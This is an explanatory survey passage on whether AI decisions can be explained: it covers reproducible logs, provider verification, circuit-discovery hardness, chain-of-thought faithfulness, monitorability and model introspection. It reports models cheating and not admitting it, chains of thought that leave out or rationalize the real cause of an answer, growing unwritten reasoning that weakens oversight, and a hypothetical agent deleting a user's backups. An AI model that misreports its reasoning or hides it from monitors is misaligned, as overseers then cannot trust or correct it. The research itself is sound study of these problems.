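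- Cooper and colleagues do cover changes of hardware. Their code for the large matrix multiplications gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia processors. The attention part still uses code that might differ.

Cankaya leaves the fast software alone and records the conditions instead. Five facts are enough to reproduce the scores exactly: the type of processor, the exact weights, how the provider split the model across processors, the software versions, and the batch size at each forward pass. All but the last rarely change, and the last is one whole number per pass. (Reproducing the choice of tokens from those scores takes the sampling settings and the random seed as well.)

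An auditor doesn't need the original type of processor to rerun a computation exactly. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia processors on an ordinary computer. In a test on the attention part of a small Qwen model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, but Cankaya found nothing in their code that would require new methods. If a provider keeps its old weights, exact reruns now depend mostly on good record-keeping.

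### Checking that a record is genuine

A log contains the name of the model the provider claims to have used. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, in which the outputs of 11 did not statistically match those of the published weights. An investigator who reran a conversation from one of those 11 services on the published weights would be explaining a different computation from the one that produced the original output.

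Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that uses only the recorded tokens and the seed for the random numbers. When a model samples, the software can add random noise to each token's score and take the highest total. If $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ the noise and $T$ the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts, the checker reruns the model over the recorded text and computes

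$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

where $t$ is the token in the record. If the checker would have picked the same token, $\delta$ is zero. If the checker's favourite totals 5.00 and the recorded token 4.99, rounding could explain the difference, but a string of recorded tokens that total 3 would be suspicious. With this check, Karvonen and colleagues almost perfectly detected providers that had compressed the weights to 4 bits, using 300 tokens of output.

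Other methods check the activations. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider send a short code computed from some of them, and the checker recomputes it, allowing for some rounding. A similar method from Karvonen and colleagues needs just two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But they warn that a provider could write any text, run the right model over it, and submit correct activations. Those activations would show how the model reads the text, even though the model had not made the decision in it. The check with the seed is much harder to cheat this way because it tests the choice of each token.

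Both kinds of check require the weights, which the makers of closed models don't release. Cryptography can in principle prove that a run was correct without revealing them, but this still takes an enormous amount of computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and proved five of them in 21 minutes. Their method always proves the first and last pieces and picks the other three at random, so a single false piece among the remaining 161 would have about a 2% chance of being discovered. The proof also applies only to a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and Lim and Yong state that it is not evidence that the original run took place.

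### From numbers to reasons

Suppose the owner of the deleted backups has a genuine record of the whole session. The record is 59 GB and contains about 30 billion unlabeled numbers. To interpret them, someone first has to decide what to read, such as individual neurons or features that a separate network has extracted, and then find out what each one represents.

The record alone can't settle that, because it contains only one run. In the toy network from earlier, the Dallas prompt gave T = 1, K = 1 and N = 1. The log would show the same three values whether N needed both T and K or just copied T. An experimenter can find out which by changing K and seeing what happens to N. In a network with three units, the answer could also be worked out from the weights, but with millions of neurons the practical way is to alter something and run the model again. Likewise, Shone and Dunlap could connect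 a neuron to the name "John" only because they compared its effect across different prompts. A model that still runs is therefore more useful to an investigator than a complete log from a model that doesn't.

The model may also have decided to run the delete command thousands of tokens before writing it, while drafting a plan. Tracing only the few forward passes that produced the command would then reveal little more than the model following its plan.

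An agent may also rely on other models. Suppose it asked a cheaper model to summarize the notes file, and the summary left out a line saying to keep the snapshots until March. The agent's activations would contain nothing about that line, so an investigator would have to trace the second model to explain the deletion. The two models are connected only by the text they exchanged, which the ordinary event log records. The log doesn't explain what happened inside either model, but without it the investigator wouldn't know which model to examine.

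### How hard is it to find the part that mattered?

One might hope to automate the work with a program that finds the small part of the network responsible for a decision. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computing this takes. They call a circuit $C$ *sufficient* for an input $x$ if it gives the same output as the whole model $M$ when every other neuron is set to zero:

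$$C(x) = M(x)$$

The whole network is always sufficient, so the useful question is whether a circuit of at most $u$ neurons exists. Llama-2-70B has about 2.3 million MLP neurons, too many for a program to try every combination, but a cleverer method might exist. Adolfi and colleagues proved that for several questions of this kind, no method is efficient in every case, unless a large family of famously hard problems turns out to be easy. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.)

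| What to find | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | Hard (NP-complete) | Hard |
| A small set of neurons whose patching carries over an output | Hard (NP-complete) | Hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Efficient | Open |

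The hard questions remain hard even in networks with few layers. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one doesn't help either, because no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum.

The problem in the last row of the table is easy to solve. If we switch off neurons one after another, the output is unchanged at first but presumably different once they are all off, so at some point switching off a single neuron changes it. The neurons still on just before that point form a sufficient circuit, and the next neuron switched off is essential to it. A program can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range where it must lie, which takes about 22 runs for 2.3 million neurons. But the circuit may be of little use, since a million of its neurons could be idle.

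Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what practical tools do. They discuss a method from 2023 that removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes. The method is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problem, but it suits the easy one. They think this helps explain why the circuits these tools find often include unnecessary parts or fail on inputs outside the test set.

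The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it. They proved their results for plain multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a unit. The results bear on searches among the neurons of a transformer, which contains such perceptrons, but a search over fewer and larger units could be easier. The proofs also don't settle whether it would help to accept a circuit whose output is only close to the model's. For a single input, one can translate the hard questions in the table into a standard logic problem. Software for solving that problem isn't guaranteed to be fast, but it often works well in practice.

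The hardness results mean nobody can count on an efficient method for finding the smallest circuit, but an explanation doesn't need the smallest one. The smallest circuit could even leave out a second route to the same answer, such as the shortcut in the Dallas prompt, and a structural explanation has to include that route.

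## Can the model simply be asked how it decided?

Instead of searching for circuits, the owner of the deleted backups could ask the agent why it deleted the folder. The agent might answer that the snapshots were old and nobody had opened them for months. But the model generates that answer after the deletion, in new forward passes over a longer text that includes the deletion and the owner's question. Attention heads in those passes can still read activations from earlier positions, so a true report is possible. The model could also infer a sensible motive from the text, as a stranger reading the log would. Something like this inference probably explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one.

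The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated models for cheating, meaning reaching a goal in an unintended or unauthorised way. Every model it tested tried to cheat, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts, its *chain of thought*, can be part of what causes its decision, because every later forward pass takes it as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) therefore describes the chain as a possible latent variable, an intermediate quantity in the computation much like an activation. When developers train a model to reason this way, they reward the final answer and don't directly supervise the text before it. The text therefore has to help the model reach a good answer, even if it doesn't accurately explain how the model did so. A model may also settle on an answer before writing any reasoning, then write steps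 that lead to it.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements that a chain of thought must meet to be a faithful explanation. One of its examples is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. The table shows how such a chain could fail each requirement.

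| Requirement | What it demands | A chain that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step affects the answer | Someone changes "the third side is 13" to "the third side is not 13", and the model still answers 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the written steps | The prompt contains the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies 32 without mentioning where it came from |
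| Completeness | The chain includes every cause that was critical | The model remembers that 5, 12 and 13 go together, but the chain mentions only the theorem |
| Soundness | The steps follow the rules of good reasoning | The chain works out the third side as 16, then adds 13 |

For a chain of thought to count as faithful, Barez and colleagues ask for a simplified causal model of the computation that gets the important factors and their relations right. The chain doesn't have to describe every internal operation.

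Soundness differs from the other three conditions because a model that reasons badly can still describe its reasoning accurately. For example, a faithful explanation of a loan refusal may have to mention the font on the form, if the font affected the decision. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not a strict requirement, although they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The other three matter more to someone who wants to know how a decision was made.

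Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and GPT-4o sorted them by what they claim about it. In 21.7% of the papers, either the method (18.6%) or a claim about safety or deployment (3.1%) depended on the chain being a true account. Another 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but based nothing on them. Among medical papers, the share that depended on chains was 40%, though that is only 14 papers out of 35. The figures did not decline over the period. They are estimates, because GPT-4o worked from selected excerpts and may have misjudged some papers.

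### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

An experimenter can tell whether a chain of thought leaves out an important cause only if they already know one of the causes, so they usually plant one.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option the model had picked, even when it was wrong.

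In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting, rewording or corrupting the chain and checking whether the answer changed. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model was finding the square root of 144 and still answered 12 after the experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

This kind of test has the same weakness as ablation. If a backup takes over once the step is removed, the answer stays the same even though the model used the step in the original run. Barez and colleagues point out that the test can also err in the other direction. An edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer could change simply because the text is strange.

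By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length before answering, and Chen and colleagues tested two of them. They put a suggested answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and looked at cases where the model switched to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

These percentages depend a good deal on the hints. Barez and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Chua and Evans, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a model without the special training, mentioned them 7% of the time, so the training seems to help.

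A hint's absence from a model's explanation doesn't show how the model reached its answer, but Lindsey and colleagues were able to trace the computation in one case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and used it to reach 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The written derivation lists real intermediate values but reverses the order in which they arose.

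Models can also give unfaithful explanations on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions that should get opposite answers, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to give the same answer to both, justifying it with different reasons each time. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers took the eight models that showed the pattern least often and raised the number of responses per question from 20 to 100. On average, about 77% of the pairs flagged earlier still met their criteria.

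### Do hint tests exaggerate?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat an incomplete chain of thought as unfaithful. Any chain that summarizes a large network's activity in a few sentences has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this by generating 128 chains per question and measuring how often at least one chain out of $k$ mentions the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and a hint attributed to a professor, the figure rose to almost 0.9 at $k = 16$. It stayed below 0.5 for the two other models. They conclude that a substantial part of the measured unfaithfulness is consistent with incompleteness.

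They are right that a rate of 25% doesn't mean Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented the other 75% of its chains. A chain can leave out the hint and still contain steps that the model used. But the owner of the backups has one chain and not sixteen. Suppose each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. The chance that at least one out of 16 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

so a result of almost 0.9 is compatible with 87% of the individual chains leaving the hint out. The omission is not a minor one either, because these tests use only cases where the hint changed the answer. A reader who doesn't know about the hint will expect the model to give the same answer without it, and will be wrong.

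Another objection is that people also misstate the reasons for their decisions. Barez and colleagues reply that people's reasons in critical fields can be checked against evidence such as official documents, and that training can teach a model to keep its aims out of the text. They add that we can inspect a model's activations but can't freely inspect a person's thoughts. The last point seems the most persuasive, because it means engineers could work towards the higher standard for models.

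### Detectors that compare the text with internal activity

Two systems from 2026 use activations to judge whether a particular chain is faithful.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called CIE-Scorer. In each sentence of a chain of thought, the detector selects a few tokens where the model was unsure what to write and where a different choice would have changed what followed. It traces which features contributed at those tokens, and a small trained network compresses the result into a list of numbers. The detector also averages the sentence's activations at layer 15 to represent the displayed text.

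The detector now has two versions of the chain, each with one point per sentence. It links every point to the next one and to later points that resemble it. The score is a distance between the two versions, which grows when corresponding points or links differ. Shen and colleagues trained the system on labelled examples to give faithful chains small distances and unfaithful ones large distances.

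Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present the other detector, VERITAS, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Wang and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question, and collected the words most associated with the faithful ones, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations point towards these words at each layer and at five stages of the text. A simple classifier turns the measurements into a probability that the chain is faithful.

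VERITAS averaged 74% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. Small language models that judged the same chains by reading them averaged about 54%. CIE-Scorer's accuracy ranged from about 69% to 78%, depending on the type of question.

These scores measure agreement with labels that don't come from the model's mechanism. In FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark both groups used, experts labeled the chains by reading them for signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that justify an answer already chosen. Wang and colleagues also used BonaFide, where the prompt contains a misleading hint and a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's objection therefore applies to BonaFide's labels as well.

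By Wang and colleagues' count, the experts labelled 273 of the 400 logic chains faithful, so a program that approved every chain would be right 68% of the time on that set. CIE-Scorer scored only slightly higher on logic questions, at 69%. But it did catch some unfaithful chains, which such a program never would, and Shen and colleagues may have tested it on a different mix of faithful and unfaithful chains.

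A more basic problem with VERITAS is that it often examines activations from a model that didn't write the chain. Models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote many of the test chains, which Wang and colleagues then ran through Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B to get activations. Those activations show how Llama or Qwen reads the text, not how the original model produced it. The detector may have learned to recognise what unfaithful text looks like, which could help decide which chains deserve a closer look. But even a correct verdict from either system wouldn't tell the owner the agent's real reason.

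### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to do some tasks without writing out intermediate steps. On such tasks, the written steps have to be part of the computation because of how a transformer is designed.

A network with 96 layers can perform only a limited number of sequential operations in a single forward pass. Processing more tokens doesn't lengthen this sequence, because each layer can read only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token that the software picks and appends. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each of which needs the previous result, and each layer can do one step. The network can do at most 96 steps per pass, so at least two intermediate results must go through the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a bound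 of this kind in 2026, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026).

Models can do a quickly growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, while earlier models had managed about 6 minutes at most, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The times are estimates, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to other decisions. Still, AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties overseers rely on have weakened. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than they anticipated.

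Better training on text seems to be one cause of unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when they have lower perplexity after their initial training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. draganover's LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the residual stream through the same layers several times. If so, it can do more steps in sequence before it has to write anything.

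An experimenter can test whether a model needed its chain of thought for a particular task by running the task again and making the model answer immediately. If the model still succeeds, it may not have needed the chain. If it fails, the chain's wording may still not be what helped, because extra tokens also let the network do more computation in parallel. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models that had failed certain problems solved them when allowed to produce meaningless filler, such as dots. A fairer comparison therefore replaces the chain with filler of the same length.

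When the model fails with filler and succeeds with its own chain, the answer depended on something in the text. The experimenter can then edit individual steps. If changing the third side of the triangle from 13 to 14 changes the perimeter from 30 to 31, the written number is a variable in the computation, with a known location and a measured effect. This provides most of what a structural explanation requires, but it leaves out how the forward passes got from one written step to the next and any factor that influenced them without appearing in the text.

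Even when a model needs to write out a chain of reasoning to reach its answer, the sentences may not mean what they appear to mean. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* examined school mathematics problems, with nothing in the set-up that encouraged models to hide their reasoning. Correct answers often came with invalid steps, and more often on the harder problems, where one would expect the chain to matter most. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases in which small Gemma and Qwen models adopted a hinted answer only when they wrote a chain. The usual explanation for misleading chains, that the model is justifying an answer it would have given anyway, doesn't fit these cases.

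Deciding to delete a folder probably takes far less sequential work than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. The agent could have made that decision within a single forward pass, whatever it wrote beforehand. If it had calculated which of several hundred interdependent files it could safely remove, its written intermediate results would be much better evidence of how it decided, and the owner could test them by changing one and rerunning the rest.

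## How much of its own processing can a model learn to report?

If an agent decided within a single forward pass to delete a folder, a true account of that decision has to come from its activations, and the model can put only part of their content into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence of this limit. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic searched several Claude models for the activations that the models can talk about.

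### The Jacobian lens

Their method measures how a small change in the middle of the network affects what the model goes on to write. Let $h_{\ell,i}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, and let $z_j$ be the final stream at position $j$. A small change to $h_{\ell,i}$ alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each number in the final stream moves per unit of change in each number of $h_{\ell,i}$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

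$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h_{\ell,i}} \text{ over the prompts and all positions } j \ge i$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates what it would add to the final stream in an average context. The model's own output matrix $W_U$, after a rescaling step, then turns the result into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

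The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on.

Averaging across prompts removes effects that depend on the particular prompt. Suppose a step along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 in three prompts. The average is 0.5, so the lens links the direction to "spider". If the effects were 1.5, −0.8 and −0.7, the average would be zero and the lens would show no link, even though the direction affected the score in all three prompts.

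The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, and only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a typical position. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance, and it had recognisable content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

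Although the J-space is small, it can determine an answer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6". On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

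The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction just contains some "8". Those swaps took effect later in the network than the spider swap did, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs.

### What the model cannot put into words

To find out whether a model can also report what lies outside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues split Sonnet 4.5's representations of concepts into a J-space part, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Then they swapped the chosen sport for another in only one of the two parts at a time, with equal strength. The new sport appeared among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they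 also stopped the new sport from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position, across a band of layers. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics dropped less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

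The model may be unable to describe most of what it does well without the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, it answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

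Even a correct report may not come from the variable that guided the behaviour. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to track how many characters each line contains, yet no numbers appear in the lens while it does so. When the researchers asked the model about the width of one passage, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

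The 10% figure is a share of variance, which measures how much activations vary rather than how much they matter. The spider swap, for example, had a large effect even though it changed only a small component. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a model could describe a tenth of its processing. The lens can name only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. Even a clear list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

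Anthropic invited outside reviews of the work and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced several of the findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 prompts. Nanda finds the evidence for a store of intermediate variables convincing, but points out that the lens shows which variables a model holds and little about how it computes them. It will also miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Nanda therefore recommends using it to suggest explanations and is less confident about using it to confirm them.

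Two other reviewers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, suspect that models, like people, often misdescribe processes they have no access to, and give Claude's account of how it adds numbers as an example. The lens can find intermediate results in arithmetic, such as 21 and then 42 before the answer 49, but listing them would not show whether the model had carried a one.

### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

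A concept in the J-space is available for report, but the model may not be able to tell that it is there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding concept vectors to the residual stream. To get a vector for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey told the model that someone might have injected a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one.

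With the "all caps" vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It said so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Other models did so less often. Lindsey warns that other details in such replies, such as a remark that the thought seemed "overly intense", may be invented.

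In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But if the experimenter had also added a "bread" vector to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. The conversation up to the question was the same in both cases, so the different answers must have come from the activations. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes draw on its earlier states when it explains itself, and that those states can mislead it.

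In an easier version of the injection test, Gurnee and colleagues started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept. It did so in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% when they switched off 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers, chosen because they pass J-space content between positions. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower the rate. However, a J-lens vector raises the score of its own word by construction, so the model may have said the word without recognising anything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes this objection to a similar experiment. But the injected word appeared only at the point in the reply where the model had to name the thought, which is evidence against the objection.

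In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that correctly detecting an injected thought shows introspection. The injected thought is the only unusual thing in Lindsey's test, so a model that merely noticed something odd would score just as well. The researchers added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

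### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider could?

If a model's report relies on its internal states, it should be more accurate than a guess by someone who sees only the text. Researchers call this advantage *privileged access*, and several apparent cases of it have not held up.

In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and could then tell whether its temperature, the setting for how random its choice of words is, had been high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with the guesses of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models had no advantage over the others in judging their own temperature. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, a model generally said its temperature was high, whatever the setting.

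Singh and colleagues found the same problem in tests that use labels computed from a model's own activations. In one test, a model is given sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", each with a label that depends on how strongly the model's activations point in some direction. It then has to predict the labels of new sentences. A simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well as the model. When the directions had no connection to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

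In another test, a model had to choose one of three labels to predict how strongly its own knowledge would compete with a false statement in the prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of France." On one set of labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names from each example was right 57% of the time.

Singh and colleagues discuss two experiments that offer evidence on the other side. In one, by Binder and colleagues, a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour could. Singh and colleagues point out that the first model could have done this by working out what it would say, without inspecting its own processing. In the other, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the factors in a choice according to random numbers. The models could then state those weights accurately, and no outsider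 could have guessed them from the question. But they may have learned the weights as facts about themselves during training, instead of observing their effect on each decision.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Training on answers from interpretability tools

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to describe its activations correctly, because nobody checks its descriptions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used interpretability tools to produce tens of thousands of correct answers to three kinds of questions about models' computations, then trained models to give those answers.

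| Question | How they got the correct answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of input activates this feature? | Automated tools ran the model on many texts and described those that activated the feature |
| What happens if an activation changes? | They copied an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and recorded the output |
| Would the answer change without the hint? | They ran a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "Hint: B" |

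For the first two kinds, the explaining model received the feature or activation in place of an input token's vector. For the third, it received only text.

One experiment tested for privileged access by training both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as correct only if it correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

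| Explaining model | Activation changed | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a far larger difference than the choice of model. The untrained Qwen said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did in roughly half. This agrees with the experiments in which models used a hint without mentioning it.

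Qwen explained itself better than Llama did, but access to itself may not be the reason. When Li and colleagues asked for descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, with scores of 77 and 76 out of 100 for similarity to the correct descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first fitted a translation between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues conclude that similar activations make for better explanations. Their "self-explaining" model is also a trained copy that describes the original, because training changes the copy's weights.

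Similarity still helps in practice by reducing the number of examples needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures of how well it described its own activations. Qwen's final scores were lower, and it reached 24% to 66% of them.

### Training on words and opinions that changed the answer

Two other studies used simpler tools that need no access to activations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, measured the influence of a word $w$ on a model's answer $\hat y$ by blanking it out:

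$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w})$$

Here $x$ is the text and $x_{-w}$ is the same text without the word $w$. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.40 without "hate", the influence of "hate" is 0.55. Doi and colleagues trained two models from the Tulu-2 family to name the most influential word. An explanation passed if blanking out the named word changed the model's answer.

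On social media posts, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Even the correct explanations used in training passed only about 30% of the time, because for most posts no single word can change the answer. Results were less consistent elsewhere, and the smaller model got worse at naming influential words in news headlines.

A model trained to explain its answers by naming words also got better at rewriting a post so that its own answer would change, which is a different kind of explanation. It improved less on new tasks. After training on social media posts, the pass rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on logical inference questions and 4.4 points on news topics. Models trained to give other kinds of explanation mostly didn't improve on new tasks.

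A model can name the most influential word without judging whether the word made any difference. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to make that judgment by adding something to a question and checking whether the answer changed. For example, they inserted "secretly" into "Jordan stayed late at the office", which might change the answer about Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit. In other questions they added an opinion, such as that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. The model earned a reward if it mentioned an addition that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't.

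The score is the correlation between whether the addition influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions the addition scores zero. Two 8-billion-parameter models started near zero and reached up to 0.664. If a model mentions the addition about half the time, a score of 0.664 means it is right in roughly 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On new sets of questions with the same type of addition, the best score was 0.691.

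But the models learned much less about types of cause they weren't trained on. After training on inserted words, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.178 on inserted opinions. Training on opinions didn't help it with words, and neither kind of training helped Qwen3-8B with the other. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions changed the answer, and they didn't update these records, so part of the improvement may have come from the models changing their decisions to match the records rather than from better reporting.

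Models were also trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. They learned to do this fairly well for the type of addition they had trained on, but when asked for an explanation, they still often wrote that the addition had made no difference. Teaching a model to detect an influence therefore doesn't ensure that its explanations will mention it.

### Reading the mechanism or predicting the tools

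In all three studies, the model learned to give the answer that a tool would give. It could do this by learning what the tool usually finds, for example that "hate" tends to matter in a complaint. It could also work out what it would say without the hint, which doesn't require remembering how it reached the original answer. The model would be reading the mechanism only if it used a third method, drawing on activations from the original run.

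Comparing the model with another model helps rule out the first method if the two are similar enough. Li and colleagues' comparison of Qwen with Llama is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with a model closely related to Qwen would be.

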